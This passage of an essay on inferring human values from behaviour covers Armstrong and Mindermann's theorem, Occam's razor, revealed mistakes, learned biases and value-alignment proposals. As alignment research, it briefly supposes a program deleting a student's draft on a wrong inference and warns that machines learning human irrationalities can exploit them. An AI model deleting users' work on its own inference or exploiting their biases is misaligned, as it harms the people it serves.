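The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. It uses the reward function R with the widest gap between the highest total a policy can earn, M, and the lowest, m. A policy that earns G under R earns −G under −R, where the highest possible total is −m. Its regret is therefore M − G under R and G − m under −R. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

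Suppose a machine has to hand the woman one apple while she is in company, and the right apple is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If it hands her the large one, its regret is 0 or 2, depending on which apple she wants. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 either way. No policy has a lower worst-case expected regret than the coin toss, so nothing the machine has learned about her behaviour helps it improve on that worst case.

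The bound concerns the worst case and doesn't show how likely that case is. An observer would also need to know how probable each planner is, which behaviour doesn't show. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission thought this part added little to the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, and advised them to emphasise their argument about simplicity more.

### Can Occam's razor pick the right pair?

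There are always silly explanations that fit the data, and scientists usually dismiss them by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the same preference works for planners and rewards. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object.

They argue that a short program can turn any compatible pair into any of the degenerate ones. The program applies the planner to the reward function to get the policy, then uses a few more lines of code to produce the degenerate pair from that policy. So if the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits to write down, and the conversion takes 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

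The length of a program depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair is written "0" and every other pair is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if these conversions, and negation, add no more than a small constant c to the length. For reasonable languages, they prove that the degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest compatible pair, and that negating a pair changes its length by at most c. These results depend heavily on the definition of reasonable, but the definition is plausible for ordinary programming languages, in which finding the highest score takes a loop and a comparison.

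They consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not a pair whose planner is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

These proofs allow the true pair to be the simplest, with the degenerate pairs only slightly more complex. They also allow a pair and its negation to differ greatly in probability. In the standard mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so if c is 20 bits, the true pair could be about a million times as probable as its negation, or about a millionth as probable.

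Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that Occam's razor picks the wrong pair also depends on the claim that any pair people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the simplest pair. They call this claim a conjecture and argue for it informally. First, a reasonable pair has to include a great deal of detail about human biases. For example, people who have just been reminded of the last digits of their social security number will pay more for goods if the digits are high, and the pair has to specify how much more for each person and product. Second, judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between individuals and over time in the same person, so choosing one set of judgements adds information that isn't in the policy. Third, people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

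The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these reasons don't support the conjecture. The true pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate human behaviour, which is also very complex. If it is, a program for a degenerate pair has to contain the true pair to compute the policy, so it is slightly longer. He also objected that the same reasoning would seem to show that Occam's razor can't find the laws of physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, but they could instead have no laws and treat the whole history as the initial condition, or have a single law that this history happens.

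Armstrong answered that a reasonable pair, unlike the policy, specifies how far each of a person's actions falls short of what would be best for her. This shortfall is different in almost every situation under a reasonable pair, but under the degenerate pairs it is either zero everywhere or the same at every step. So a program for the reasonable pair has to generate both the behaviour and the shortfalls, and it will be longer unless there is some simple way to get the shortfalls from the behaviour. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong needed to prove, because if the true pair is the simplest source of the behaviour, the program needs nothing extra to generate the shortfalls. Armstrong agreed that this was possible but thought that anyone who believed it should provide evidence.

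Kokotajlo seems to be right on the narrow point, since nothing in the paper rules out his hypothesis, but the conjecture is still plausible. Evolution didn't build people by writing down a reward function and then a planner, so there is no obvious reason for the shortest program for their behaviour to contain those two parts. Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient, partly because the simplest account of a person will probably have many components and people will disagree about which count as her values. Theorem 1 and the regret bound hold whether or not the conjecture is true, but the title's claim that Occam's razor is insufficient depends on it.

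### What each proof holds fixed

Kőszegi and Rabin hold the planner fixed. Their person always takes the option with the highest score, and only the scores can change with the menu. Her choices therefore reveal her preferences within each menu, but not which menu would make her better off. If she takes a pear from a tray, the pear was the best thing on that tray for her, but she might have been better off with a different tray.

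Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar result. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that if the agent is noisily rational, and the observer knows how actions lead to new situations and how much the agent discounts the future, behaviour determines the reward function except for a "potential". The potential assigns each situation a number, which is subtracted from the agent's reward when it leaves that situation and added, discounted, when it arrives there. If nothing follows the choice, the potential just adds the same constant to every option in a situation, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's proof. Rawat and Rust note that reward functions that differ by a potential generally stop producing the same behaviour if the consequences of actions change, so an observer can learn more by watching the agent in a changed environment.

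That remedy doesn't work against Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which fixes only the environment and the policy and leaves both the planner and the reward function free. Their result is much more general, but it is easier to avoid. An observer who assumes that the woman with the apples is perfectly rational rules out four of the five pairs. In the remaining pair, she wants the small apple whenever she has company. The observer then has a definite answer, but has mistaken her manners for a taste for small apples.

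Armstrong and Mindermann briefly discuss revealed preference in their published 2018 paper, outside the review of related work. They cite Samuelson's 1948 article as the most explicit attempt to derive preferences from behaviour. They say that assuming rationality is often acceptable as an approximation, but warn that someone who fails to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail. They also cite Hume, and work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people depart from rational choice, but not Sen, or Kőszegi and Rabin. One of the paper's reviewers had mentioned that work in economics on the rationality of agents could be worth citing, but didn't name any.

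## What has to be added to behaviour

People work out what others want every day and often get it right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they do this even though the theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour applies to human observers too. If people tend to agree about what a friend wants, and about when she is being irrational, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

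Two such assumptions can rule out most explanations of a person's behaviour. If we assume that the woman who picks the large apple when alone and the small one in company does what she likes when nobody is watching, we can rule out three of the five pairs. Either she always wants the large apple and is being courteous in company, or her wants change with the company. If we also assume that her taste in apples doesn't depend on who is in the room, she must be acting out of courtesy. Both assumptions are plausible, but no record of her choices supports them, and someone who thinks that solitude brings out people's worst habits would reject the first.

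### A false belief about a coin

Kőszegi and Rabin assume something about what a person wants, use that assumption to identify her mistake, and then use the mistake to infer something else she wants. Their example is a woman betting on a fair coin. They assume that she prefers more money to less, and that how much she values money doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

| Earlier flips | Money gamble she takes | Money gamble she refuses | Fruit gamble she takes | Fruit gamble she refuses |
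|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads | $85 if heads, $120 if tails | $120 if heads, $90 if tails | 4 apples if heads, 4 oranges if tails | 5 oranges if heads, 5 apples if tails |
| Three tails | $120 if heads, $85 if tails | $90 if heads, $120 if tails | 4 oranges if heads, 4 apples if tails | 5 apples if heads, 5 oranges if tails |

When she has seen no flips, she reverses all four choices. She takes the money gambles that she refuses in the table and prefers five pieces of fruit to four.

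After three heads, both money gambles give her an even chance of $120. If she doesn't win the $120, the gamble she refuses pays $90 and the one she takes pays $85, so she has chosen the worse gamble whatever her attitude to risk. She must think that tails is more likely. After three tails, she makes the opposite mistake. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a side which hasn't come up for a while is "due".

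Her fruit choices now make sense, because she expects tails after three heads. She thinks the first fruit gamble will probably bring her oranges and the second apples, and she gives up a piece of fruit to get the first, so she must like oranges more. If she puts the chance of tails at 60% and each extra piece of the same fruit is worth the same to her, she must value an orange at more than three and a half apples. Her choice reveals this preference, but it doesn't actually get her more oranges. Her chance of getting oranges is one half either way, and if she gets them, she gets four instead of five.

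The method also supports conclusions about welfare. Suppose the woman could choose between the same two money gambles on the coin that has just come up heads three times, or between two slightly worse gambles on a new coin, one paying $120 or $89 and the other $84 or $120. She would be better off with the new coin, because she would choose sensibly and get $104.50 on average, rather than $102.50 with the old one. If she could pick the coin, she might well pick the old one, because its gambles pay more and she thinks she can predict it.

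*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) gives the general procedure. The economist assumes just enough about preferences for bets to reveal beliefs, and compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, she looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains the person's behaviour elsewhere. The procedure also works for people's beliefs about themselves. When hungry, a person may bet that she will order a full meal on a later date, and when full, that she will order an appetizer, although her order will depend only on how hungry she is on that date. A study by Louis Giordano and colleagues found something similar with real drugs and money. Long-term heroin addicts who had recently had a dose paid less for a future dose of a heroin substitute than addicts in withdrawal, although both groups were buying for the same future situation.

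The theorem still applies to the coin example. If the woman simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads, she has made no mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that this explanation fits all her bets, but they reject it because it is odd and because an economist could learn nothing from it about whether she prefers apples or oranges. These are good reasons for choosing one theory over another, but both theories fit the same behaviour.

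Kőszegi and Rabin reply to the charge that such economists impose their own values by saying that their conclusions respect the person's values because they come from her own behaviour. That reply is fair in the case of the oranges, but the method needs a fact to compare beliefs with, such as the odds of a coin toss or what someone later orders. It would help much less with the boy who would have left the larger apple to be polite, because he isn't wrong about any probability.

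### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody has a complete list of human mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. But a program that assumes noisy rationality can't distinguish this from her overestimating the work and wanting to finish even later. A program that assumes she overvalues short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so she can do it again.

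Shah and colleagues asked whether a program could learn the planner from data instead. This is impossible without assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also tried adding a second assumption, either that what the person wants is known to the program in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. Knowing what the person wants in some tasks serves the same purpose as assuming that the woman with the coin likes money. It lets the program learn which mistakes a person makes when her aims are known, and use this to infer her aims in other tasks.

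Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents moving around small mazes, in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. They used six kinds of agent: an optimal one, one that saw only nearby rewards, one that underestimated its chance of slipping, one that overestimated it, and two that overvalued immediate rewards, one of which anticipated this bias in its later choices. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. After inferring an agent's reward function, the program used it to plan a route for the agent, and the researchers measured how much of the best possible reward that route earned.

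| What the program did | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the agent was optimal | 67% |
| Assumed that the agent was noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

The result in the last row is close to what we would expect from the theorem. In new mazes, this version predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Its planner and reward function together fitted the behaviour very well, but the reward function was almost useless.

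Shah and colleagues were still fairly pessimistic, because their program learned planners with a neural network that could only plan approximately. With an exact planner built for an optimal agent, they recovered 98% of the reward when the agent was optimal, against about 87% with the learned planners. The exact planner also did well with agents that had a bias but no noise. But it recovered only 9% with an agent that was optimal apart from noise, and 72% on average over all twelve agents, so their results favour learning more than their summary suggests. However, the agents were all simulated, and Shah and colleagues admit that it is a strong assumption that people make the same mistakes in different tasks.

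Mistakes can make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational agent avoids the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so its path doesn't show which one it wants. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. This helps only an observer who already knows that the agent is overoptimistic. But Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a machine that learns people's irrationalities can also exploit them.

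The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already explained in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, why better predictions wouldn't solve the problem. His "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered even this an open problem. Machine learning usually treats a more accurate model as a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine needs a model of her mistakes, which specifies the parts of her behaviour to discard.

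Christiano expected such a model to be no easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. People are not rational agents with some noise added, and the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising may be reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's values. He thought a simple model of error was good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

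Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They propose assuming that people are *resource-rational*, meaning that they make good use of limited time and computing power. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. Unlike a long list of biases, this assumption gives a general principle for predicting mistakes, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

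The assumption that people make the best use of limited computation rules out the suggestion that they are working hard to get what they don't want. It does so by assuming that people's thinking serves their preferences, which is a reasonable assumption but a normative one. It doesn't rule out a reward function that rewards a person for whatever she does, since acting on that takes hardly any planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty, and say that utility functions need some constraint on their structure. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier considered a version of the idea in which behaviour that looks irrational today was the best use of limited computation in our ancestors' environment. They objected that this version takes human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's.

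### Reports, programs and texts

A more direct approach is to ask people what they want or how happy they are. Sen thought economists had been too dismissive of this kind of evidence. It particularly helps with the limit that Kőszegi and Rabin proved, because a survey can compare a person's happiness across menus. But the comparison assumes that a 7 out of 10 means the same to her from one menu to another. Kőszegi and Rabin say much the same about psychologists who study smiles and neuroscientists who study brain scans. All these methods rely on something beyond choice and the assumption of rationality.

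A happiness survey may also show that a choice made people less happy without showing whether it was a mistake. Suppose people become less happy after moving to a richer neighbourhood because they compare themselves with their new neighbours. They may have made a mistake by failing to foresee this. Or they may have foreseen it and moved anyway, because they would have felt even worse about letting envy decide where they lived.

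Asking people what they want helps less against Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem than it seems to. Saying something is also an action, so a complete policy already includes every answer a person would give to every question. A planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants fits her answers as well as an honest one does. Most people would assume that she is usually honest, and that assumption rules out many such planners, but her answers can't establish it.

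Looking inside the agent adds evidence that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think she has the better hand, or she may want Bob, think he has the better hand, and hope to flatter him by losing. As *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* puts it, her behaviour constrains the combination of her beliefs and wants, but neither separately.

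Suppose Alice is a program whose code we can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Although both make the same move, the first seems to want money and the second seems to want Bob to win.

We could also watch Alice play other hands, especially ones in which she knew Bob's cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* grants that the uncertainty doesn't really persist once we have a richer model of her. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice this would tell us what a human Alice wanted, but only because we already make a huge number of normative assumptions about other people.

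Reading the program requires assumptions too, because a variable called "chance of winning" may not measure the chance of winning. Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* considers a part of the program whose output rises when Bob looks confident. It might be estimating how good his hand is. But if Alice thinks that Bob is a bluffer, a high output could mean that she expects him to have a bad hand, and then she would be folding in order to lose. As with the negated pair, reversing both the meaning of the variable and the goal leaves the program and its behaviour the same.

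Armstrong answers by looking at how the part is connected to everything else. If its output for a given manner goes up whenever Bob turns out to have had a good hand, and down when the hand was bad, then treating it as an estimate of his hand is much more natural. He thinks that only a few interpretations make sense when a program is rich enough and deals well enough with the world, and he suggests that brain scans could help in a similar way with people. This approach is promising because it uses facts that the theorem leaves out, but Armstrong's harder cases still leave much to interpretation. If Alice's model of a teammate is terrible and gets worse with every game, she may be trying to understand him and failing, or she may be losing on purpose. Armstrong would decide by checking whether the bad model belongs to a larger part of the program that is clearly about the teammate.

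People have also written a great deal about what matters to them and which choices they regret, and language models offer a way to use this text as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that models trained on it approximately learn the meaning of concepts such as "helpful" and "honest", which would be hard to infer from decisions alone. The researchers propose using that knowledge inside a more structured model, in which a person evaluates her options by several standards, weighs the standards against one another where she can, and then decides.

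In effect, the text supplies the normative assumptions. A model trained on thousands of complaints about missed deadlines will predict that the graduate student underestimated the work. That prediction still assumes the complaints are sincere. People also differ in their judgements about rationality. A better model would predict these judgements more accurately, but that wouldn't settle whose judgements should count when they conflict.

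Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to relying on unstructured text to represent values. If developers tell a model to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the word "helpful" doesn't settle what it should do. People asked for their values often reply with political slogans. After a long conversation with a model, it is hard to tell which preferences the user already had and which the model suggested and she accepted.

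Edelman and colleagues prefer a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. One question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People who had wanted it to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion came to talk about whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair. This is good evidence that people accept the method, but weaker evidence that the interviews found values people already held, because the worry about accepted suggestions also applies when the interviewer is a language model.

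### Changing the target

All these proposals try to recover something that lies behind behaviour. The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel argued in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) that welfare economics doesn't need to. They define welfare in terms of choice itself, so that, roughly, x is better for a person than y if she never chooses y when x is available. Her choices may vary with what they call *ancillary conditions*, such as the order of the options, which someone choosing on her behalf would ignore.

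The theorem doesn't undermine this definition, because the definition doesn't refer to a hidden reward function. But it often gives no answer. The woman with the coin takes one money gamble after three heads and the other when she has seen no flips, so by this definition neither is better for her. To conclude that she would be better off with the higher payment, an economist has to discard the choice she made after three heads, on the ground that she had misjudged the odds. Bernheim and Rangel allow exclusions of this kind. The grounds are clear with a coin, but Edelman and colleagues point out that in general the theory of preference doesn't specify which conditions are ancillary or how much information is enough. Economists have to bring those judgements from outside the theory. Even then, the definition doesn't settle Sen's question, because a person may consistently choose what is worse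 for her.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt that there are true preferences to recover. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they argue that behavioural economists tend to picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology, whose true preferences would appear without the faults. Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He may have no false beliefs and have made no error of reasoning. He may simply feel more like cake when it is in front of him, and in that case there is no fact about which he would choose if he were free of error.

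This problem differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's, because they assume that a person has a true reward function. If Infante and colleagues are right, the man in the cafeteria doesn't have one, so no amount of extra evidence would reveal it. Their objection seems strong in the cake example but much weaker in the coin example, where the woman has a plainly false belief and should go on choosing oranges when no coin is involved.

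Sugden himself thinks economists should care about people's opportunities to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. A machine built on this principle would widen people's choices instead of guessing at their true preferences. But Kőszegi and Rabin's proof is a problem for this approach, because people can be worse off with more options. For example, someone tempted by sweets may be happier with only fruit in the house.

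Some recent work on AI alignment draws on Sen to argue that preferences are the wrong target. Edelman and colleagues cite his 1973 paper and his 1977 paper, *Rational Fools*, for the claim that revealed preference is a poor measure of benefit. A person's choices may reflect her values, but they may also reflect addiction, social pressure or a passing fad, and a preference ordering doesn't distinguish between them. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. They also cite *Rational Fools* and Elizabeth Anderson for the point that people don't always decide as individuals pursuing their own preferences.

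Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a later argument of Sen's, which they also attribute to Martha Nussbaum. People's preferences adapt to what is available to them, so someone who has lived under oppression may have stopped wanting what she could never have. A machine that had an exact model of her preferences and satisfied them perfectly might still do little for her welfare. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann elsewhere, when they discuss how to infer preferences from people who make mistakes.

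The two papers propose different replacements. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value. For example, a value must matter to a person as part of living well, and not only as a means to something else, so wealth wouldn't normally qualify. Edelman and colleagues compare these restrictions to a grammar, which limits how people can speak without dictating what they say. The comparison slightly understates how restrictive the models are, since they would exclude wealth even for someone who sincerely regarded it as part of a good life. But the models do make their normative assumptions visible, so people can dispute them.

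Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people affected agree on those standards. Such a system relies less on inference from behaviour, because an assistant can follow a rule against manipulating its user without knowing her reward function. It still has to infer what she is trying to do when she asks for help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an ordinary reward function may be good enough for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people doing these tasks are usually willing to trade off things like quality and cost.
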